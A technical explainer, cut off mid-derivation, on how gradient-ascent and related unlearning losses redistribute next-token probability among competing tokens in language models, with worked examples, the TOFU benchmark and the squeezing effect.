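# How gradient-ascent unlearning moves probability to competing tokens in language models

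## Next-token probabilities and the losses that push them down

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. For large language models, the demand comes from privacy law (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to erasure), copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge. Retraining the model without the unwanted text usually takes too much compute. A common alternative is to fine-tune the finished model until it gives that text a low probability. The simplest method of this kind, gradient ascent (GA), reverses the direction of the ordinary training updates on the unwanted text.

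A language model's probabilities for the next token always sum to one. When training lowers the probability of one token, the probabilities of some others must rise, and gradient ascent does not specify which. Redistribution is the movement of probability from the unwanted token to its competitors.

### From hidden state to probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It assigns every entry a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and four continuations: "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08.

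Such numbers come out of two steps at the end of the network. Each layer computes a vector, the hidden state, at every text position. A final matrix, the output head (many papers call it the unembedding matrix or LM head), turns the last hidden state into one raw score per vocabulary token, the logit. The output head holds one row for each token, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the rule for a single score: multiply the last hidden state by that token's own vector. In symbols, token $v$ with row $w_v$ gets the logit $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

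$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the next-token probabilities as the softmax of the product of the output head and the normalized last hidden state, which is the $h$ above.

The table below assumes that the vocabulary contains only the four tokens of the example. The logits are invented to reproduce the example's probabilities, and the last column shows the effect of lowering only the logit of "all" by 2.

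| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability | Probability after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2.70 | 14.9 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| the | 2.42 | 11.2 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| your | 1.63 | 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The other three logits have not changed, but "the" now has a probability above one half. Softmax now divides by a smaller total, so each competitor's probability grew by the same factor, about 1.6. A real gradient-ascent step also changes the competitors' logits, so their probabilities usually grow less evenly. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the logit for "all" by 2 gives exactly the same probabilities as raising each of the other three by 2.

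### Whole responses and teacher forcing

Unlearning methods usually target responses of many tokens. The chain rule of probability, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) takes as its starting point, breaks the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<i}$ for the response tokens before position $i$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The ordinary training loss is the negative of that sum, often divided by the number of tokens.

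Each factor conditions on the true preceding tokens. Scoring or training a model this way is called teacher forcing. When a model generates text, it instead conditions on the tokens it has already produced. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it might produce "Charles", append it to the context and then produce "Darwin". Teacher forcing scores "Darwin" after "Charles" even if the model, after some unlearning, would begin its answer with another name. An unlearning loss therefore lowers the probability of "Darwin" in a context that the unlearned model may never reach by itself. If the model does begin with another name, it is continuing a text that the loss never scored.

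### The standard of success

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained model is trained only on the retain set, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the fine-tuned model behaves like it. Because training is random, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution over models as retraining. In practice, researchers settle for a small distance between the two distributions.

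At each position in a forget text, the forget token is the true next token, and unlearning lowers its probability. Every other token in the vocabulary is a competing token.

Matching a retrained model is a different goal from making the forget token as unlikely as possible. A model trained without any text about an author can still sometimes predict the author's genre correctly, so an unlearned model that gives the right genre a probability of one in a billion has lowered it too far to match.

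### The TOFU benchmark

Retrained models are rarely available for real systems, so much of the experimental work uses small artificial datasets, for which retraining takes little compute. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned existing models (Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5) on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). The comparison model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Since the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data should be the only source of facts about them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

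One of TOFU's invented authors is Carmen Montenegro, who "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". TOFU measures how well a model retains such a fact in three ways.

**Probability** is the teacher-forced probability of the true answer $a$ to question $q$, adjusted for the answer's length: $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Because of this adjustment, the score can stay high even when the token that carries the fact has become unlikely. For example, if that token's probability has fallen to 0.01 in a ten-token answer, but the other nine tokens are stock phrasing with probability 0.99 each, the score is still about 0.63.

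**ROUGE-L recall** measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's answer when the model always picks the most likely next token. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU questions before fine-tuning on the dataset's authors and 0.98 afterward. The first score was presumably above zero because answers repeat words from their questions. An unlearned model that scores near zero therefore produces less of the true answers' wording than a model that was never trained on them.

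**The truth ratio** compares wrong answers with the right one. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five false variants in the same mould (one has "Romance"). The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{mean over false variants } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

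A low ratio means the model favours the truth. If unlearning makes all six sentences ten times less likely on this adjusted scale, the ratio stays the same, which is useful because the model still favours the truth as much as before.

Maini and colleagues derive their main metric, forget quality, from the truth ratios. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set could have come from the same distribution as those of the model that never saw that set. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second metric, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the three measures on the retained authors, on real authors and on world facts.

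The measures can disagree. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may start giving wrong answers while the true answer keeps its old probability, which they describe as an illusion of forgetting. In other cases, the true answer loses probability but remains the most likely, so the model keeps producing it. None of the three measures shows everywhere the lost probability goes. The truth ratio comes closest, but it covers only five of the false sentences a model could write. Finding where the probability went requires reading the whole next-token distribution at the position where the fact appears.

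### The losses

Gradient ascent maximizes the ordinary training loss on the forget set. Written as something to minimize, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over prompt-response pairs in the forget set. Zhang and colleagues give the rationale: the original training lowered the loss on both sets, so raising it on the forget set should roughly revert that set's share. This is an intuition about optimization, with no theorem for language models behind it. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further.

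Gradient ascent gives every response token equal weight in the loss. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Gradient ascent applies the same loss to "was born in" as to the date, although only the date is worth forgetting.

The gradient-difference loss adds ordinary training on the retain set, to limit the damage elsewhere:

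$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

TOFU weights the forget and retain terms equally and draws one random retain example for each forget example, so training compute is proportional to the size of the forget set. Other work gives the retain term an adjustable weight, or replaces it with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retained text.

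Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive. NPO is in effect gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

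None of these forget terms includes a competing token. Suppose training has reduced the probability of "Historical" to 0.01 in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro. The forget term has the same value at that position whether the other 0.99 is on "Romance", on a comma or spread over fifty genres. NPO's reference model doesn't change this, because the loss uses only the probability that model gave to the same forget response. The retain term specifies target tokens, but for other prompts, and it affects the forget prompt only through shared weights. Ren and colleagues write that later methods were partly motivated by this missing target, because gradient ascent makes the forget text less likely without specifying what the model should output instead.

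### Why the missing target looked like an advantage

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early paper, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) chose gradient ascent partly because it needs no target. They wanted to stop models from giving harmful answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, requires examples of good answers, which people often have to write, while bad answers are cheap to collect from user reports. With only bad answers, they wrote, "we do not know which direction to go to generate good responses", but moving away from the harmful tokens was almost guaranteed to work. They reported better alignment than the standard method at 2 per cent of its computing time.

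When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the share of harmful replies to the unlearned prompts fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent, but the replies became mostly whitespace or nonsense. They considered this the best anyone could expect without positive examples. Their aim was to move outputs as far as possible from the harmful ones, not to match a retrained model. They also tested a version with an extra loss that trains the model towards randomly chosen, unrelated responses, which gives it a crude target.

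In their experiments, the loss on the harmful responses had passed 60 after about 200 batches, which makes those exact texts extremely unlikely, but the model still answered harmful prompts harmfully. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches. A plausible explanation is that, under teacher forcing, the loss covered only particular wordings, so probability could move to the many other harmful wordings.

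### Suppression and removal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the effect of training data out of a model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Both are called unlearning, but neither guarantees the other. A model that has learned a fact might not state it, and a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw a close likeness of him because it generalizes from its other training data.

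Researchers disagree about whether to classify gradient ascent as removal or suppression. Ren and colleagues classify it and NPO as removal methods because their designers intended removal, but argue that in practice both mostly suppress, partly because supposedly forgotten answers can return. They cite an attack that recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimized strings to the prompts, and experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless related text brought forgotten knowledge back. Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by their primary aim, but they classify gradient ascent and NPO as "output likelihood suppression" because both work mainly on the probabilities of selected outputs and neither guarantees, in general, a match with a retrained model. This label seems better because it describes what the losses contain and leaves open how much removal happens.

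Redistribution alone does not answer that question for a given model, because a model that never read about Carmen Montenegro also spreads its probability over genres, including "Romance". Answering it requires comparing the two models to see whether the probability has gone to the same competitors in similar amounts, and whether the probability of "Historical" is easier to raise in the unlearned model.

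## What one gradient-ascent step does to every logit

In the "So long and thanks for" example, only one logit fell, so every competitor's probability grew by the same factor. A gradient-ascent step also raises every competitor's logit, and it raises the logits of more likely competitors more. Depending on how the probability was distributed before the step, all the competitors may gain probability, or one may gain while the rest lose.

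The effect of a gradient-ascent step is easiest to see if we treat the logits at one text position as free variables that training can change directly. The step then depends only on the loss and the softmax function. In a real model, training changes the weights, which moves many logits at many positions.

### The step

At a single position with forget token $y$, the gradient-ascent loss is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

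Training can reduce this loss by lowering $z_y$ or by making the sum larger. Raising competitor $v$'s logit slightly increases the logarithm of the sum at a rate of exactly $p_v$, so a likely competitor offers more leverage than an unlikely one. The derivative of the loss is therefore $1 - p_y$ for the forget token and $-p_v$ for each competitor. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves every logit against its derivative:

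$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\, p_v$$

The competitors' logits rise by a total of $\eta(1 - p_y)$, which equals the fall in the forget token's logit. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on preference training, gives the total size of this gradient as $2(1 - p_y)$. For a token with probability 0.99 the total is 0.02, and for a token with probability 0.01 it is 1.98. Gradient ascent therefore changes the logits most when the forget token is already very unlikely, because the loss uses the logarithm of $p_y$. If the loss were $p_y$ itself, every logit change would be multiplied by $p_y$ and would shrink toward zero as the token became unlikely.

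Differentiating the NPO loss shows that NPO multiplies this step by $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as $r$ falls. It is the same for every logit, so NPO shortens the step without changing its direction.

The same step also changes the competitors' standing relative to one another. For two competitors $a$ and $b$, it multiplies the odds $p_a/p_b$ by

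$$e^{\eta(p_a - p_b)}$$

so whichever was likelier before the step pulls further ahead. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same pattern for reinforcement learning, where a penalty on a sampled token raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, and the top-ranked alternative's logit most.

### Which competitors gain probability

A rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. To first order in $\eta$, that average is

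$$\sum_u p_u\, \Delta z_u = \eta\left(\sum_u p_u^2 - p_y\right)$$

with $\Delta z_u$ for the change in logit $u$ and both sums running over the whole vocabulary, forget token included. Subtracting the average from competitor $v$'s own rise, $\eta p_v$, gives its relative change in probability:

$$\frac{\Delta p_v}{p_v} \approx \eta\left[p_v - \left(\sum_u p_u^2 - p_y\right)\right]$$

A competing token $v$ gains probability only if $p_v$ exceeds the sum of all squared probabilities minus $p_y$. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is, and ranges from $1/V$ when $V$ tokens share the probability equally to 1 when one token has all of it.

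A small step raises a competitor's probability only if that probability is above a threshold. When the forget token has more than half the probability, the threshold is below zero, so every competitor gains. The threshold rises as the forget token becomes unlikely and as one competitor comes to dominate, but it always stays below the leading competitor's probability, so the leader always gains.

Two invented distributions show both outcomes. Each covers a four-token vocabulary at the position where the model names Carmen Montenegro's genre. The step size, $\eta = 1$, is large so that the changes are visible.

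| Token | Before | Logit change | After | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (forget token) | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| Romance | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| Crime | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| Science | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |

On the left, the model still assigns the correct answer, "Historical", a probability of 0.70. Subtracting this from the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.535, gives a threshold of −0.165, which every competitor's probability exceeds. "Historical" loses about 0.10, and "Romance" receives roughly four fifths of it, although it started with only two thirds of the competitors' combined probability.

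On the right, "Historical" is already unlikely and the threshold is 0.654, which only "Romance" exceeds. "Romance" gains 0.090 in probability, but only 0.008 of that comes from "Historical", which started at 0.01. The rest comes from "Crime" and "Science", which the loss doesn't target. Their logits rise, but the logit of "Romance" rises so much that the softmax denominator doubles. A token's logit would have to rise by about 0.69 to keep its probability constant, and the logit of "Crime" rises by only 0.15.

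### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this concentration the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved its basic properties for multiclass logistic regression, a model that multiplies a fixed feature vector by a matrix of weights and applies softmax. Training the matrix gives the same logit changes as above, except that $\eta$ is now the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector, so a longer feature vector makes every change larger.

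Two of Ren and Sutherland's results hold for any step size and any starting distribution. The penalized output always loses probability, and the most likely alternative always gains. The second result follows from the logit changes, since no other logit rises by more than that alternative's. Their summary also lists as a guarantee that the lost probability "largely" goes to that alternative, but their proof doesn't establish this. In the same appendix, they show that when the starting distribution is uniform, the lost probability is split equally among all the other outputs.

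They describe the rest as trends:

- Outputs with high probability tend to gain and those with low probability tend to lose.
- The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked.
- The effect is stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely.

The threshold for gaining probability explains all three, but a peaked distribution causes squeezing only if the peak is a competitor. When the peak is the forget token, as in the left half of the table, every competitor gains probability.

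Ren and Sutherland illustrated the trends with a 50-class model. When all classes had a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. They then gave the model high confidence in classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. From the same starting weights, pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. They call an unlikely output like class 42 a valley of the distribution.

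*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) repeated these experiments, added a positive update and a version with 1,000 classes, and found the same pattern. In its valley case, the update changed almost nothing (the largest change was about 0.000003), and the paper describes the distribution as nearly frozen and highly concentrated. Presumably the most likely class already had nearly all the probability and could gain little more. The replication confirms the calculation but adds no evidence about language models, because logistic regression has to behave this way.

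### Evidence from preference training

Ren and Sutherland's evidence for language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The update on the rejected response is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

The experiments trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 examples from one public preference dataset at a time. For 500 of those examples, they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, such as rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers. During DPO, nearly all the tracked responses became less likely, eventually including the preferred ones, which left open where the probability had gone.

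The log-probability of whichever token the model currently ranked first was measured at each position of the preferred responses, with teacher forcing. The sum over these greedy tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses had raised the log-probability of those responses from −130 to −90.

The measurement shows that the distributions became more peaked. It doesn't show that the gains went to the tokens that were most probable at the start, because Ren and Sutherland identified the top token again at each measurement. They also measured along the preferred response, where DPO directly raises the probability of some tokens.

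A second experiment tested the cause by fine-tuning a model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down unlikely text. The greedy tokens then gained less probability during DPO, and other responses lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 per cent.

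Mouiche and Bahi's DPO runs suggest that the effect varies a lot in strength. The table shows changes in log-probability on Anthropic-HH, one of the datasets Ren and Sutherland used.

| Model | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 |

In Pythia-410M, the greedy tokens gained 5.85, far less than the 50 in Ren and Sutherland's run. LLaMA-7B showed almost no squeezing, but it is a weak counterexample because its rejected responses also lost almost no probability. Qwen1.5-7B is about the same size and did show squeezing, so size alone does not determine the outcome. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, reports consistent trends across models from 410 million to 3 billion parameters, but both 7B models are larger than that.

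Mouiche and Bahi also tried fine-tuning Pythia-410M on both responses before DPO. Unrelated responses lost less probability than under standard DPO (20 log units instead of 28), but the preferred responses lost just as much. The remedy seems to weaken squeezing without reliably protecting the preferred responses.

None of these experiments involved unlearning. DPO includes an upward push on the preferred response, which gradient ascent on a forget set lacks. Other models or people usually wrote the rejected responses, so the trained model assigned them low probability at the start. The model has usually learned a forget text well, so unlearning starts closer to the left half of the genre table. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the squeezing effect to gradient ascent and NPO, but measurements on unlearned models are needed to show whether the effect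 describes them.

### Do competitors keep their ratios?

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, make a different claim about redistribution. They argue that gradient ascent mainly lowers the forget token's logit and leaves the distances between the other logits alone, a property they call logit-ratio preservation. If the forget token $t$ loses all its probability, a competitor $s$ then ends up with

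$$p'_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

This is proportional sharing, in which each competitor receives some of the lost probability in proportion to its existing share. Zhai and colleagues use it to explain why a model that has unlearned a word may produce a synonym instead, and to motivate an unlearning method that flattens the top logits.

Their derivation uses the same loss as above, $\log p_t$, whose gradient raises each competitor's logit by a different amount. They ignore these differences by treating the change in the softmax denominator as uniform. Continuing the left half of the genre table for five steps, recomputing the probabilities each time, tests this assumption. The last two columns show what proportional sharing would give at the same probability of "Historical".

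| Steps | Historical | Romance | Crime, Science (each) | Romance if proportional | Crime, Science if proportional (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.061 | 0.27 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.071 | 0.37 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.074 | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.66 | 0.164 |

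After one step, proportional sharing is a fair approximation, since the odds of "Romance" over "Crime" have risen only from 4 to about 4.6. After five steps the odds are about 29, and "Crime" has less probability than it started with, although proportional sharing would have more than tripled it. Squeezing sets in partway through the run, even though the loss and the learning rate stay the same. "Crime" gains probability for three steps and then loses it, because by then "Historical" is unlikely enough and "Romance" likely enough that the threshold has risen above the probability of "Crime".

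The approximation lasts while the competitors' logits rise only slightly. At each step, a competitor's logit rises by the fall in the forget token's logit multiplied by that competitor's share of all competitors' probability. "Romance" starts with two thirds of that probability, so on the first step its logit rises two thirds as far as the logit for "Historical" falls. If fifty genres were equally likely, each would have a share of 2 per cent, and a fall of 10 in the forget logit would raise each of their logits by only 0.2, so the ratios between their probabilities would hold for a long time. Ratios also hold among very unlikely tokens, whose logits hardly move. For tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes the odds between them by less than 0.1 per cent.

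Zhai and colleagues assume a setting where the approximation is inaccurate, with one synonym far ahead of all the other competitors. Their conclusion about synonyms still holds, because a synonym in that position gains even more probability than their formula predicts. But the formula also predicts gains for the remaining tokens, and most of them will lose probability once the forget token is unlikely. This matters when comparing the result with a retrained model, because proportional sharing would preserve the original model's relative preferences among the other genres, whereas repeated gradient-ascent steps can leave the model almost certain of "Romance" only because it had an early lead.

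The two accounts are easy to confuse. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, set out to prove the squeezing effect but change only the penalized token's logit. If that token $m$ has its logit changed by $\delta < 0$, they correctly find that every other token $j$ moves to

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 + p_m(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

Since $e^\delta - 1$ is negative, the denominator is below one and every competitor's probability rises by the same factor. Huo and colleagues make a sign error and conclude that these probabilities all fall. Their equation describes proportional sharing, and with $p_m = 0.44$ and $\delta = -2$ it gives the factor of 1.6 from the "So long and thanks for" table. Squeezing does occur under gradient ascent, but it comes from the competitors' logits rising by unequal amounts, which this derivation leaves out.

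The optimizer can also bring the outcome closer to proportional sharing. The steps above are plain gradient steps, but many unlearning experiments, including those of Zhai and colleagues, use AdamW, which divides each variable's gradient by a running estimate of its size. If the logits were free variables, AdamW's first step would raise every competitor's logit by almost the same amount, however likely the token was, so the ratios between their probabilities would barely change. In a network, AdamW rescales the gradients of weights that many tokens and positions share, so its effect on the logits is much harder to predict.

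Shared weights may also explain why gradient ascent spread probability over random tokens in the Llama 2 models tested in *ReLearn* (2025). With free logits, the leading competitor gains at every step, so repeated steps never scatter probability over unrelated tokens. *ReLearn* reports that after NPO, by contrast, the original second choice had become the first.

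## How the push travels through the output head and late layers

A token's logit is $w_v \cdot h$, the dot product of its row in the output head and the last hidden state, so a gradient-ascent step can change the logit only by changing $w_v$, $h$ or both. Full fine-tuning changes both. The two changes shift probability towards different competing tokens, and either can also affect prompts unrelated to the forget set.

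### Training the rows of the head

Suppose first that only the head can change. Multiplying each logit's derivative by the hidden state gives the step for that token's row:

$$w_v \leftarrow w_v + \eta\,(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=y])\,h$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ equals 1 for the forget token and 0 for all others. The forget token's row moves away from $h$, and each competitor's row moves towards $h$ in proportion to the competitor's probability. At the forget position this gives the logit changes derived for free logits, multiplied by the squared length of $h$. But every prompt uses the same rows. At another position, with hidden state $h'$, the step changes the logit of $v$ by

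$$\Delta z_v(h') = \eta\,(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=y])\; h \cdot h'$$

The coefficient depends only on the forget position. The second position receives no push if $h$ and $h'$ are perpendicular, and nearly the same push as the forget position if they are similar, whatever its own probabilities are. Ren similarly splits the influence of one training example on another into the prediction gap on the trained example and the similarity between the two examples.

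A forget set has many positions. Suppose their hidden states $h_i$ share a direction, so that $h_i \cdot h'$ has roughly the same value $s$ for all of them. Adding up the pushes then gives

$$\Delta z_v(h') \approx \eta\, s \left( \sum_i p_v^{(i)} - N_v \right)$$

where $p_v^{(i)}$ is the probability of $v$ at forget position $i$. The sum is the expected count of $v$, meaning how often the model's probabilities predict it under teacher forcing. $N_v$ is the actual count, or how often $v$ really is the next token in the forget text. Along the shared direction, gradient ascent therefore raises tokens that the model predicts too often for the forget text and lowers those that it predicts too rarely.

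The example below is a calculation for an invented case, not a measurement. It has three forget positions, where the model predicts a genre, a birthplace and a surname. Each position has its own forget token and close alternative, but a line break is the leading competitor at all three.

| Token | Probability | Expected count | Actual count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three forget tokens | 0.50 at its own position | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
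| Each of the three close alternatives | 0.20 at its own position | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Line break | 0.30 at all three | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |

The line break is only slightly ahead of the close alternative at any single position, but its push over the whole forget set is more than four times as large. With $\eta s = 1$, its logit rises by 0.90 on every prompt that shares the direction, which multiplies its odds against a token outside the table by about 2.5. This has little effect on a prompt where a line break had a probability of one in a million. But the pushes repeat, and each one also makes the line break more likely at the forget positions, which makes the next push larger.

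The line break's gain does not require the shared direction to be exact. Let $r$ be a token that is the leading competitor at every forget position and never the target. Its logit rises by more than the logit of any other token $v$, and the difference is

$$\eta \sum_i \left( p_r^{(i)} - p_v^{(i)} + \mathbb{1}[y_i = v] \right) h_i \cdot h'$$

No bracket can be negative, because $r$ is at least as likely as $v$ if $v$ is a competitor at position $i$, and the bracket contains an extra 1 if $v$ is the target there. So wherever $h'$ has a positive inner product with every forget hidden state, the logit of $r$ rises at least as much as any other, and $r$ gains probability even if its probability in that context was close to zero.

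Positive inner products seem to be common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compared the hidden states of different responses to the same prompt in Llama-3-8B, using the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and found that more than 99 per cent of the inner products were positive. The share could be lower between a forget text and an unrelated prompt. The sign also doesn't show how large the push is.

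The calculation does not favour words just because they are frequent. "The" is often the true next token in a forget text, and gradient ascent pushes it down at each of those positions. A token that gains everywhere must be absent from the forget text, or occur there less often than the model predicts. There may be no such token at the start of unlearning, because a model that has learned the forget text well predicts each token about as often as it occurs.

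There is some evidence that unlearning damages words shared by the forget and retain sets. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) presents an unlearning method that solves for a single weight edit by least squares instead of training. The edit lowers the logits of forget tokens, but less so for tokens that are about as frequent in the retain set. Without this weighting, the method's overall score on MUSE News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, fell from 55.5 to 42.1. The forget and retain sets in MUSE News share much of their vocabulary, and uniform suppression also removed tokens needed for the retained text.

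Two things should weaken the rise of a token like the line break in practice. The first is the retain term, which is ordinary training and so moves the rows by actual minus expected counts on retained text. Once the line break becomes too likely there, its expected count exceeds its actual count and the retain term pushes it back down. Pure gradient ascent has no such correction. The second is AdamW, which rescales gradients and so makes the rows of all tokens that are never targets move by more similar amounts. The line break then loses much of its advantage over the other tokens in this group.

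A direct test would record expected and actual counts during a gradient-ascent run and check whether their difference predicts which tokens gain probability on unrelated prompts. No published unlearning study appears to have done this.

### Moving the hidden state

Now suppose that the head is fixed and the layers below it can change the hidden state freely. Gradient ascent moves it by

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(\bar w - w_y), \qquad \bar w = \sum_u p_u w_u$$

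which is a move towards the average row of the output head, weighted by probability, and away from the forget token's row. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) analyses gradient ascent in the same way, by passing the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true token back through the head.

The average includes the forget token's own row. Taking it out and writing $c$ for the average row of the competitors alone gives $\bar w - w_y = (1 - p_y)(c - w_y)$. Each logit then changes by

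$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(1 - p_y)\,(w_v \cdot c - w_v \cdot w_y)$$

When unlearning changes the hidden state, a token's logit rises if its row in the output head has a larger dot product with the probability-weighted average of the competitors' rows than with the forget token's row. The token's own probability matters only because it sets the weight of its row in that average. When unlearning changes the output head instead, a competitor's logit rises in proportion to its probability, regardless of the direction of its row.

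The next table compares the routes for a four-token vocabulary with invented two-dimensional rows and the hidden state $h = (2, 0)$. The step sizes are $\eta = 0.25$ for the head and $\eta = 1$ for the hidden state, which makes the effects similar in size.

| Token | Row | Probability before | Logit change, head trained | After | Logit change, hidden state moved | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
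| Historical (forget token) | (2, 0) | 0.664 | −0.34 | 0.535 | −0.43 | 0.599 |
| Medieval | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.244 | +0.24 | 0.352 | −0.22 | 0.273 |
| Romance | (1, 1) | 0.090 | +0.09 | 0.111 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| Tuesday | (−1, 1) | 0.0016 | +0.002 | 0.0019 | +0.43 | 0.0035 |

Training the head gives most of the lost probability to "Medieval", the leading competitor. Moving the hidden state lowers the logit of "Medieval", because its row resembles the row of "Historical". "Medieval" still gains a little probability because the logit of "Historical" falls further, but "Romance" gains more, despite starting with about a third of the probability of "Medieval". "Tuesday" has the largest logit rise, and its probability more than doubles. It is unrelated to genres and gains only because its row points away from the forget token's row. Real rows have thousands of dimensions, so the effect may be weaker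 in practice, but the example shows how a token can rise quickly without having been a plausible answer.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a shift of the hidden state that adds the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rows of the output matrix matter here. The final normalization also roughly fixes the length of the hidden state, so the layers below can change its direction but cannot simply lengthen it.

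Razin and colleagues proved a closely related result for preference training. They considered DPO and similar losses, with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. For a single prompt with one-token responses, they treated the hidden state as directly trainable and showed that the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

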